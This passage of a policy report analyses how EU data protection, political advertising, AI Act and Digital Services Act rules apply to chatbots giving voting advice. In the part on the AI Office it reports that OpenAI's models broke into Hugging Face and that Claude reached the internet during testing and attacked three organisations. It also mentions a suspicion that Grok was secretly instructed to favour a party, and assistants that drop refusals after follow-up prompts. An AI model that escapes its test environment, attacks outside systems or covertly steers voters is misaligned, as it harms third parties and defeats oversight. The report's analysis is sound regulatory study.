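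Article 66 lets an authority bypass the usual cooperation procedure if it believes that it urgently needs to protect people's rights and freedoms. It can then impose provisional measures in its own country for up to three months, but must explain its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the European Data Protection Board and the Commission. If it wants a lasting measure, it can ask the Board for an urgent opinion or a binding decision. The Garante did not need Article 66 to restrict ChatGPT in 2023, because OpenAI had no lead authority at the time. It would probably need Article 66 to repeat that action against OpenAI today.

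Three months is long enough to cover most campaigns. If OpenAI began choosing advertisements based on political views stored in ChatGPT's memory a month before a Dutch election, the AP would have a good case for stopping this at once in the Netherlands and letting Ireland deal with the rest later. Its case would be poor if ChatGPT merely recommended the PVV too often, because Article 66 speeds up enforcement of the GDPR but does not widen its scope.

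The urgency procedure also raises the problem of political independence that Hungary illustrates. An authority under government influence could use a real data protection fault to justify switching off an assistant that was helping the opposition. The Board might refuse to extend the measure, but the election could be over by then.

### Political advertising inside an assistant

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025, governs messages that political actors place or pay for, and other messages designed to influence a vote. ChatGPT's ordinary voting advice, even if lopsided, probably falls outside it as long as no party pays for the advice and OpenAI does not design it to sway an election. That would change if a party could buy space in ChatGPT.

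A political advertisement must carry a label and identify whoever paid for it. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, anyone who aims online political advertisements at particular people must also have collected the data from those people and obtained their explicit consent for this use. They may not use data about political opinions or target anyone they could reasonably know to be under 17. They must also keep a record of their methods and publish a yearly risk assessment.

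These conditions all apply together, so targeting a voter by her political opinions is unlawful even if she consents. This would seriously hinder advertising in an assistant. If the woman in Utrecht asks about immigration and then sees an advertisement for a party that wants less of it, OpenAI has very likely used her political opinions to choose that advertisement. A party could more safely buy an advertisement that appears to all Dutch users regardless of what they type, but it would lose the main advantage of advertising in a conversation.

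In the Netherlands, the AP supervises the targeting rules in Articles 18 and 19 and expects to become responsible for Article 20, while other regulators enforce the rest. In cross-border cases, the authorities of the country where a provider of advertising services is established supervise it, which for OpenAI again means Ireland. The AP could more easily act against a Dutch party that bought the advertisement, because a party that chooses whom to target may itself be legally responsible for how the data is used.

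OpenAI's own rules may prevent some of these problems. When it announced its first advertising tests, in the United States in January 2026, the company said that advertisements would not appear near sensitive topics such as politics. This would keep a party's advertisement away from a request for voting advice, but the statement did not cover who may buy advertisements. The rule is also voluntary, and OpenAI could relax it as it looks for more revenue. But Google and Meta both stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in 2025 because of the new regulation, and OpenAI may well do the same.

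Outsiders will soon be able to check part of this. The Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements in ChatGPT from January 2027, as Vermeulen and Lemoine explain. Researchers could search it for party advertisements before the Dutch provincial elections that March.

The archive would be less useful if an advertiser paid to change the answer itself, a risk Erikson raised. If a party paid OpenAI to recommend it more often, the recommendation would become a political advertisement and need a label. If the label were missing, a voter profile test could show that ChatGPT named the party suspiciously often, but the AP found the same pattern for the PVV without any sign of payment. To tell a paid recommendation from an ordinary error, an authority would need to see OpenAI's contracts and its instructions to the model.

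## The AI Act's rule on systems meant to influence votes

Data protection law covers what a voter tells an assistant but hardly covers the quality of the answer. Annex III of the AI Act lists the sensitive uses that make an AI system high-risk, and point 8(b) includes any system "intended to be used for influencing" how people vote or how an election or referendum turns out. The rule applies to an AI voting aid such as keus.nl. Whether it applies to ChatGPT when a voter asks for advice depends on the meaning of "intended". No company has to meet the high-risk requirements before 2 December 2027.

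### What counts as influencing a vote

The most detailed interpretation of point 8(b) so far is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the act means. In September, the European Partnership for Democracy wrote in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), its analysis of the draft, that the Commission would adopt the final version by the end of the year.

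A system falls under point 8(b) only if its provider intends it to influence an election or people's voting behaviour, and people are directly exposed to its output. Voting behaviour includes whether people vote at all, and the rule covers elections at every level from European to local. The system does not have to succeed, so an authority would not have to prove that a chatbot changed anyone's vote, which none of the Dutch, Hungarian or Danish tests could do.

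The second condition excludes tools for running a campaign. A party can use AI to schedule rallies, manage volunteers or predict which donors will give again without the system counting as high-risk. It can also have AI draft its slogans, provided that people in the party review and deliver them. EPD objects that software for analysing voter data is often used directly to produce targeted messages, and wants the Commission to classify it as high-risk in those cases. The exception hardly matters for voting advice, because the voter reads the AI's answer directly.

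### Three examples

The clearest example is an AI voting aid that collects people's views and shows them the party that fits best. The European Commission lists this as high-risk because a personal recommendation can steer someone towards a party. This applies even if the tool is neutral between parties. The rule mostly excludes the media, but it covers a newspaper that offers such a tool.

StemWijzer is probably not covered, because a fixed questionnaire with fixed scoring does not count as an AI system. If two websites asked the same 30 questions and ranked parties, only the one that used a language model would have duties under the act. This is sensible because anyone can redo StemWijzer's calculation.

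A party might configure ChatGPT with its election programme, instruct it to win over undecided voters and put it on the party's website. The Commission's examples also include this kind of chatbot. High-risk status would not ban it, since persuading voters is a legitimate part of an election, but someone would have to make sure it met the requirements.

Under Article 25, the party would take over the provider's obligations, as does anyone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk. OpenAI would no longer count as the provider of that particular system. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online version of the provision with this year's amendments marked, lists the help the original provider must give: technical documentation, information about known limitations, and access for testing.

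OpenAI would owe none of this if it had clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The party would then have to document a product whose training it knows nothing about. It probably could not comply, and would have to find a supplier that accepts this use. The same article requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model, but a company that forbids the use is unlikely to sign one.

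The hardest example is the ordinary case of a voter who asks ChatGPT which party to vote for. Nobody has reconfigured the system, and it would make no sense to treat the voter as a provider for typing a question, so if OpenAI does not have the high-risk duties for this advice, nobody does.

### Is voting advice an intended purpose of ChatGPT?

The act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. It has a separate term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for predictable uses outside that purpose. Both terms suit a product with a single use, but CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels regulation think tank, notes that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems can be harder to discern.

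On one reading, a use counts as intended if OpenAI can foresee it and tolerates it. The general part of the European Commission's guidelines supports this reading. If a company presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help a company whose examples or marketing promote it.

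The Commission would also leave out of the high-risk category general-purpose systems that "offer sufficient safeguards against a use influencing electoral processes". Its examples are a chatbot that clearly replies that it cannot give voting advice and one that provides only neutral facts, such as voting times, registration procedures and links to the parties' websites. EPD infers that a chatbot without such safeguards can count as high-risk, like a dedicated voting aid. Researchers had already raised this possibility in October 2025, as Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien reported.

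There is also a practical argument for this reading. A voter can get much the same recommendation from ChatGPT as from a small AI voting aid, so it would be odd to burden an IT specialist who runs such a website but not OpenAI. OpenAI can hardly claim that it didn't know ChatGPT was recommending parties, since the AP reported this publicly in October 2025.

On the other reading, neutral advice is not meant to influence anyone, and a provider can exclude that use in its terms of service. The Commission's draft also offers some support for this reading, because it requires that a system be directed towards electoral influence, and "not merely be incidentally capable of it". The draft leaves out general recommender systems, such as those behind social media feeds, even though the Commission accepts that they can sway political opinions. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for help with any task, and an answer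 designed to reflect the user's own views is meant to help her. In the Italian case, OpenAI said it tells users that ChatGPT is not intended to give advice.

If every foreseeable and tolerated use became an intended purpose, the act would have little need for a separate category of foreseeable misuse. People also use ChatGPT to compare job applicants and mark essays, and recruitment and education are on the high-risk list too. On that reading, ChatGPT would be high-risk on several grounds unless OpenAI convincingly excluded each of these uses.

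A recent amendment to the act further supports the second reading. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and, separately, systems that lack adequate safeguards and produce such images as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The legislators apparently thought that "intended" alone would not cover the second group. They could have added the wording about foreseeable outcomes to point 8(b) but did not. This counts against the first reading but does not rule it out, because lawmakers have more reason to spell out the limits of a ban than those of a risk category.

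The argument from neutrality is the weakest of those against covering ChatGPT. The Commission counts a purpose-built tool as influencing votes even if it only matches people with parties, so it cannot consistently hold that ChatGPT does not influence votes when it makes the same match. The argument from intention is much better and closer to the wording of the act. A court could reasonably decide either way. An authority that wanted to use point 8(b) against OpenAI during a campaign would therefore have to expect a dispute about whether the rule applied, and that dispute would outlast the campaign.

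### How good do the safeguards have to be?

The Commission's test for chatbots depends on whether their safeguards are "sufficient", but its two examples, refusing to give voting advice and giving neutral information, can be hard to apply to real answers. In the Hungarian test, ChatGPT and Gemini often declined to advise and then advised anyway. Those answers included a refusal, as in the first example, but the rest was not neutral information. In the BBC's Welsh test, some assistants stopped refusing after follow-up prompts, so an inspector who asked only one question would have missed the failure of their safeguards.

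EPD calls the draft's point about chatbots "somewhat buried" and asks the Commission to state which safeguards would keep a system out of scope. A usable rule might set a maximum share of test conversations, including follow-up questions, in which the assistant may recommend or rank parties. Without such a figure, OpenAI could update ChatGPT during a campaign, and neither the company nor the regulator would know whether the update had made it high-risk.

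The test also gives companies a strong reason to refuse to give voting advice. Refusing every request avoids the high-risk duties that come with giving advice, even careful and accurate advice. OpenAI would very likely refuse. The AP asked for this in October 2025, but it would also end the advice that brought just over half of the voters in Atkinson and Saproza's German test closer to a party they agreed with. In practice, point 8(b) would do more to discourage general-purpose assistants from answering than to set a standard for good answers.

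### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system on the high-risk list can still avoid high-risk status if it does only minor work. Article 6(3) allows this in four situations: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The European Commission wants to interpret all four narrowly. Its election example is a tool that checks the tone of campaign texts people have already written.

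The Commission considers that a system that produces a specific recommendation plays a decisive part, even if a human has the last word, and that one that scores or ranks things does more than a procedural task. It therefore rejects the kind of argument that the maker of an AI voting aid might make, that the tool is preparatory because the voter makes the final choice. A chatbot that only finds the passages about farmland in each party's programme would be much easier to defend as preparatory, since the act lists searching and indexing as examples of preparatory work.

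None of the exemptions is available to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her preferences, interests or likely behaviour. Inferring from the opinions of the woman in Utrecht that she belongs with the PVV fits this definition closely. The operator of a website that has no accounts and stores nothing might argue that its visitors are anonymous and that it therefore processes no personal data. That argument would be hard to make for ChatGPT, which can draw on what a user said months ago. Even the anonymous website would still have to fit one of the four situations to be exempt.

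Providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption. The European Parliament and Council simplified the registration of exempted systems in the EU database this year, but a provider must still write down its assessment before launch, and the authorities can ask to see it.

### What high-risk status would require

Most of the requirements were written for systems used by professionals, such as recruiters who review rankings of applicants, and some suit voting advice better than others.

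The accuracy requirement is the most useful. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, to perform consistently, and to come with a statement of its accuracy and how that was measured. The act sets no percentage. When a profile copies a party's positions exactly, the right answer is that party, and a provider could report how often its system names it. For other profiles, the best match depends on the formula used, so the provider would have to choose one and defend it. Even so, the provider would have to measure and declare its system's accuracy, which the AP and Liberties had to assess from outside.

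High-risk systems must automatically record events that help to identify risks, and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. After an election, an authority could use these logs to see how often an assistant recommended each party and how often it declined to recommend one. But a log that links a recommendation to a user is also a record of that person's political opinions, so the logs would be much safer if they didn't identify users.

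Companies might want to study real voters' opinions to check their systems for bias. The Omnibus allows them to use such sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, is not enough. The AP's invented voters are synthetic data and were enough to reveal a strong pattern, so a company would rarely be able to show that it needed data from real voters.

Before launch, the provider has to prepare technical documentation showing how it developed and tested the system. This is probably the heaviest burden for a small company, which may however use a simplified form. No outside body would have to approve the result, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses that involve one. A careless provider could therefore certify a tool that recommends parties from the wrong town. Unlike in March 2026, an authority would then have legal grounds to order the provider to fix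 the tool or take it offline.

The human oversight requirement fits voting advice worst, because nobody reviews the chatbot's answers before voters read them. Article 14 requires that people can understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The sensible equivalent for voting advice would be staff who monitor the overall pattern of recommendations during a campaign and can switch them off when one party disappears from the answers.

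### Which authority would enforce the rule

For election systems, unlike most others on the act's high-risk list, Article 74(8) requires a member state to assign supervision to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions of independence. Those conditions come from the EU's directive on data protection in law enforcement. A government could not lawfully keep the task in its own interior ministry, which would ease some of the worry about a national authority in a country like Hungary under Fidesz. Formal independence guarantees little, however, if a governing party can fill the posts with loyalists.

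The European Data Protection Board recommended that countries choose their data protection authorities, according to *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024), a post on a Hungarian data protection blog. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a study of the 14 national arrangements known at the time, found that some countries had given these authorities no role. Member states had to designate their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025 or risk infringement proceedings, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. The Dutch government was still drafting its law seven months after that deadline.

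These authorities can demand much more than the AP could in its two studies. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data the provider used to train and test it. They can also see the source code if everything else has proved insufficient. With this access, the AP might have found out why chatbots overlooked the CDA.

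But no national authority will use these powers against ChatGPT, because the Omnibus rewrote Article 75 to make the AI Office exclusively competent for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. One of the exceptions concerns point 8 of Annex III, which covers both the courts and elections, but it applies only "as regards the administration of justice". Election systems built this way therefore go to the AI Office.

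The new article also gives the AI Office any AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT has qualified on both grounds since the Commission designated it in August 2026. The three examples therefore end up with different supervisors:

| Example | High-risk under the draft guidelines? | Who is the provider? | Who supervises? |
|---|---|---|---|
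| A small Dutch company's voting aid, built on Claude | Yes | The small company | The Dutch authority |
| ChatGPT answering a voter's question | Disputed | OpenAI | The AI Office |
| A Dutch party's campaign chatbot on its own website, built on ChatGPT | Yes | The party | The Dutch authority |

Some systems could fall on either side of the division in the table. If the Dutch party offered its campaign chatbot inside ChatGPT, the chatbot might count as part of a very large online search engine, and the AI Office would then supervise it. Microsoft's Copilot is also hard to place. Where Microsoft builds it on OpenAI's models, the model and the system have different providers, so a national authority would be responsible unless Copilot is part of Bing, which the Commission has also designated.

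Centralised supervision makes sense because OpenAI offers one product throughout the EU, and 27 national authorities might interpret "sufficient safeguards" differently. But the independence that Article 74(8) requires of national supervisors is not required of the AI Office. The Office is part of the Commission, which has political interests of its own and was a campaign issue in Hungary. The strictest guarantee therefore applies to the supervision of small tools but not of the assistants that most voters use.

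A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it. The request must name the provider, describe the facts and give good reasons for the suspicion. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. If these rules had been in force when the AP published its first test on 21 October 2025, and the AP had sent a request that day, the AI Office could have replied as late as 21 February 2026. That would have been almost four months after the parliamentary election and less than four weeks before the municipal elections.

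The European Parliament and Council also want the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits to come first for a service like ChatGPT, though the AI Office could still investigate a breach afterwards. Regulators may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission enforces both laws, so it could hold data about ChatGPT's voting advice that its own AI Office may not use.

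### Sixteen months without requirements

According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk requirements were due to apply. Legislators postponed the requirements because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities.

| | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
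|---|---|---|
| Start of the requirements for the Annex III list, including point 8(b) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Older systems exempt unless their design changes significantly | Those on the market before 2 August 2026 | Those on the market before 2 December 2027 |
| AI Office's role where one company makes both model and system | Power to supervise | Exclusive competence, also within a corporate group |
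| AI systems in very large search engines and platforms | No separate rule in Article 75 | Exclusive competence of the AI Office |

The new division of powers has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The AI Office is therefore the only authority that may enforce the act against ChatGPT as a system, but it cannot enforce the high-risk requirements for the first sixteen months. The Dutch provincial elections of March 2027 and the French presidential election that spring both fall in this period.

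Some older systems will stay exempt for longer. The exemption covers a type of system rather than each copy, so it could apply to ChatGPT, which has been on the European market since 2022. OpenAI would lose the exemption the first time it significantly changed ChatGPT's design after 2 December 2027. Replacing the underlying model, which OpenAI does often, would probably count as such a change.

A small voting aid could stay exempt from the high-risk requirements for years. If a company launches one in November 2027 and afterwards updates only the parties and their programmes, it could reasonably argue that the design has not changed. Voters might still be using the exempt tool in the 2029 European Parliament election.

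## The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models and the AI Office's powers

The AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to voting advice before December 2027, but its rules for general-purpose AI models already bind the companies behind the main assistants. Those rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules require the makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which under the Act can include harm to democratic processes. An assistant probably does not create such a risk merely by recommending the wrong party to voters. The AI Office's publicly known requests to companies have been about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and none is known to have concerned an election.

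### Which models are covered

A model falls into the strictest class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers), according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Ten thousand chips that each performed a quadrillion operations a second would reach the threshold in about twelve days.

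A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is less capable than its training figure would imply, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This power could matter for voting advice because a company may well run the free version of its assistant on a smaller and cheaper model than the paid version, and the free version probably reaches more voters.

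The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on these duties assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the relevant part of the code, they named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. They also warned that hundreds of models might soon meet the threshold, and asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. That limit makes sense for biological weapons, but for voting advice it would focus the AI Office on the newest models, when the ones that matter are those that most people use.

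Companies have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act's duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This probably makes little difference to the leading assistants, because their makers often replace the underlying models.

*Article 55* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires companies whose models carry systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by trying to make them misbehave. The companies must also assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The article does not mention elections.

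### Where elections come in

The act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The definition does not mention elections, but in the preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 110* includes foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes among the possible systemic risks. It adds that a model's reliability and fairness influence such risks. A recital helps courts interpret the act but does not itself create a duty.

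The code of practice turns these general words into a procedure. It is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter gives companies two ways to identify systemic risks.

A company must assess four risks for every model in the class: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and "harmful manipulation". It must also draw up its own list of other possible risks, for which the code gives examples including risks to democratic processes, risks to freedom of information, and false content. The company then analyses each risk on that list and decides whether it is systemic.

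The European Partnership for Democracy complained in *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) that the code mentions democracy only under harmful manipulation, although the examples for the second list also name democratic processes. The organisation is right that the code gives companies very little idea of what to look for. It asked for a separate category for elections, with threats such as deepfakes, invented news about voting procedures and personalised political advertising. Even its proposed list does not include an assistant that matches voters with the wrong party. The closest item is bias that marginalises certain voices. The AP published its first chatbot test seven weeks after the paper.

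Most of the companies whose products appear in the Dutch, Hungarian and Danish tests have signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed one chapter:

| Company | Assistant or model | Safety and Security chapter | Transparency and Copyright chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Gemini | Signed | Signed |
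| Anthropic | Claude | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Signed | Signed |
| Mistral | Le Chat | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Grok | Signed | Not signed |
| Meta | Llama | Not signed | Not signed |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Not signed | Not signed |

Companies that have not signed the Code of Practice must still comply with Article 55 if their models are classified as posing systemic risk. They have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the one relevant to elections.

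### Is a bad match "harmful manipulation"?

The code describes harmful manipulation as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It singles out long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect as particular concerns.

Some of this fits voting advice fairly well. ChatGPT reaches a large population, its answers are personal, and a Tisza supporter whom it directed to DK could not easily have noticed the error. But the word "strategic" is a serious obstacle, because it implies that somebody, or perhaps the model itself, is pursuing an aim. Neither the AP nor Liberties saw deliberate bias in ChatGPT's results, and an assistant that names the wrong party because it knows too little about the right one is not acting strategically.

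The definition would fit much better if a party used a model to hold thousands of tailored conversations with undecided voters. It would also fit if a company secretly instructed its own assistant to favour a party. Fratzscher suspected something like this of SuperGrok. Unlike an outside tester, the AI Office could ask xAI for its instructions to the model.

That leaves the second list, which does not require intent. If OpenAI assesses a new model before the Dutch provincial elections of March 2027, it has to consider risks to democratic processes. The possible causes listed in the code include a tendency to make things up, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance, which resemble the Dutch and Hungarian findings. ChatGPT has so many users in the EU that OpenAI could hardly argue that a fault would not spread.

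OpenAI's best argument against having this duty is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Weaker models also match voters with the wrong parties, probably more often, so it is odd to call the problem specific to the most advanced ones. Simon disagrees and argues that the act already requires companies to assess foreseeable harm to democratic processes, including the kind that Liberties found. In support of Simon's view, one could add that people ask ChatGPT about parties because it is so capable at other tasks, and that they would not take voting advice from a much weaker chatbot.

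This is a reasonable argument about why the harm is large, but it doesn't quite meet the test. Under the code, reach contributes to a systemic risk, but the link to high-impact capabilities is essential. A company could therefore defend a written conclusion that skewed voting advice was not a systemic risk, but it could not defend having never considered the question.

If a company did accept the risk as systemic, the code would let it choose the criteria for defining risk levels. The code requires levels based mainly on what the model can do only for the four compulsory risks, and such levels make little sense for party matching. The company could, for example, decide not to release a model in a country before an election unless the model recognised 95 of every 100 voter profiles that copied a party's positions exactly.

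### Why persuasion is a different risk

The compulsory category targets persuasion, and there is now good evidence that AI is highly persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

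The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance, practised live for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000. In a follow-up, the experts trained against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at key moments, but still lost. They matched the AI only when the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster. The conversations were text only, so a canvasser on a doorstep may do better.

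The code singles out influence that people cannot detect, but such influence is not necessarily stronger than open argument. Suppose a chatbot argued against a user's views on taxes whenever the subject came up, without telling her that it was trying to persuade her. She would be less on her guard, but the subject might seldom come up in ordinary use, so the chatbot would have far fewer chances to argue than in an open conversation about taxes.

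Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion, which changes what people think. Testers of voting advice found a different fault, in which an assistant names a party that does not share the user's opinions but leaves those opinions unchanged. A CDA supporter whom a chatbot matches with the PVV may still hold all her old views when she votes.

The two risks multiply each other, however. The share of voters whom an assistant misdirects is roughly the share who ask it, times the share of those who are given the wrong party, times the share of those who follow the advice. For example, if 50 out of 1,000 voters ask, which is close to the British figure for 2026, and the assistant names the wrong party to 20 of them, a quarter of whom follow its advice, then five people vote for a party that suits them less well. A more persuasive assistant would increase the share who follow the advice, while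 a better-informed one would reduce the number who are given the wrong party.

The AI Office therefore needs separate tests for persuasion and matching. Researchers measure persuasion by asking people for their views before and after a conversation and comparing them with a control group. Measuring matching requires no human participants, since a voter profile test only counts party names. ChatGPT in March 2026 could have passed a strict persuasion test while failing to recommend Tisza to the party's supporters. A company that assessed only the compulsory category would probably have missed this fault in Hungary.

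### What the AI Office can demand

Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office, according to SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. The AP could not use these powers itself, however strong its evidence, and would have to persuade the Commission to act.

The AI Office can request information and documents from a company and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. These two powers would fill most of the gaps in the outside tests. It could find out which model Dutch users of the free ChatGPT were talking to, or test a model with and without OpenAI's instructions to see where a bias came from.

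The AI Office has less power to get something changed. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request measures against a risk only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". If it read the Liberties report in April, it would have to run an evaluation before it could ask OpenAI to fix the problem. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations that companies carry out themselves. If the AI Office needed as long, its evaluation would take up four weeks of a campaign.

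The phrase "at Union level" creates a further difficulty, since an election takes place in one country. OpenAI could argue that if its assistant omits a Hungarian party, the problem is confined to Hungary. The AI Office could answer that testers had found assistants favouring some parties and overlooking others in the Netherlands, Germany, Hungary and Denmark, so the weakness is European even though those harmed differ from country to country. That answer seems strong enough to justify at least an evaluation.

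The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, or have the company withdraw or recall it. This would be far out of proportion to a bad party match, because businesses and other services may depend on the same model for non-political work. A negotiated fix is more realistic. If a company offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding. OpenAI, for instance, might commit to testing every new model with profiles of all parties on the ballot.

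Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. The Commission must first hear the company's side and show that it acted intentionally or negligently. A company that ignored repeated published warnings about an accidental bias might well be negligent. But the Commission would still have to prove that the company had breached a duty, which depends on how the dispute about systemic risk is resolved.

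### What it has done so far

In the first year, before it had enforcement powers, the AI Office received information from companies and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. It has kept this approach. The European Commission's official Q&A on the new powers, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls the dialogues a "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

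The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not tell Euractiv which companies had received them.

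In the best-known case, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic also said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used".

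On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawyers question whether the act covers the incidents, because it exempts research.

None of these requests is known to have dealt with elections. The phrase about monitoring how models are used is broad enough to include voting advice, but nothing suggests that the AI Office meant it that way. The office may also have raised elections in its dialogues, but these are confidential, so voters cannot tell whether it is working on the problem or has not looked at it.

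The AI Office's priorities are easy to defend, since an AI agent that breaks into other organisations is more urgent than a lopsided list of parties. But some five months after the companies disclosed serious and undisputed incidents, the Office had not opened a formal investigation. A complaint about voting advice would start with weaker evidence and a weaker legal basis, and most campaigns last only a few weeks.

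Staffing may be part of the reason. When the code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the work on its safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They praised its staff but described them as few and constantly busy with urgent deadlines.

### Checking companies against their own rules

A regulator can avoid some of the argument about systemic risk by checking whether an assistant does what its maker says. Companies have promised different things. OpenAI's 2024 announcement was about refusal, while Google's agreement with the Dutch interior ministry covers its search engine and is about redirecting users to an official website. Anthropic's promise to stay in contact with the ministry is too vague to test.

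Before releasing a model, a signatory of the code must send the AI Office a report that includes the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model). The AI Office can therefore look up whether OpenAI still wants ChatGPT to refuse voting advice.

If the company's list of refusals includes voting advice, the AI Office can test how often the refusal fails by giving the model a voter profile and asking a few follow-up questions. If the list does not include it, the company presumably means its model to give voting advice, and the AI Office can ask how it checked that the answers were accurate. High-risk status depends on whether voting advice is an intended purpose of the product, and leaving it off the list would weaken any later claim that it is not.

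A third kind of promise is that a model treats left and right alike. An even-handedness test gives the model mirror-image requests, such as one for the best case for a wealth tax and one for the best case against it, and compares the quality of the replies. This is a sensible way to look for political bias, but it could easily have missed the AP's finding that the Dutch chatbots favoured one party on the left and one on the right. That pattern looks fairly balanced between left and right even though other parties lose out, so a test for voting advice has to count every party.

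Breaking a public promise is not in itself an offence under the act. But if OpenAI told the AI Office, in reply to a formal request, that ChatGPT refused to recommend parties, and tests showed that it regularly recommended them, the Commission could fine the company for supplying incorrect information. The Commission would not have to prove that anyone's vote had changed, or that a bad match between voter and party was a systemic risk.

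Under the code, companies also promise outside evaluators free access to models and protection from retaliation, which would help groups such as Liberties if companies accepted them as evaluators. But the conditions are poorly suited to elections, because a company may delay publication of an evaluator's findings by up to 30 business days, or about six weeks. If Liberties had relied on the code's protection for its Hungarian test, OpenAI or Google could have held back the results until after the election.

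## The Digital Services Act: from questions to Bing in 2024 to ChatGPT's designation in 2026

For general-purpose models, the AI Act mentions elections only in its preamble, but Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their services' negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, so OpenAI must make this assessment from January 2027. The Commission had already tried to apply the DSA to a chatbot in 2024, when it questioned Microsoft about Bing before the European Parliament election.

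### Four hundred questions before the 2024 European election

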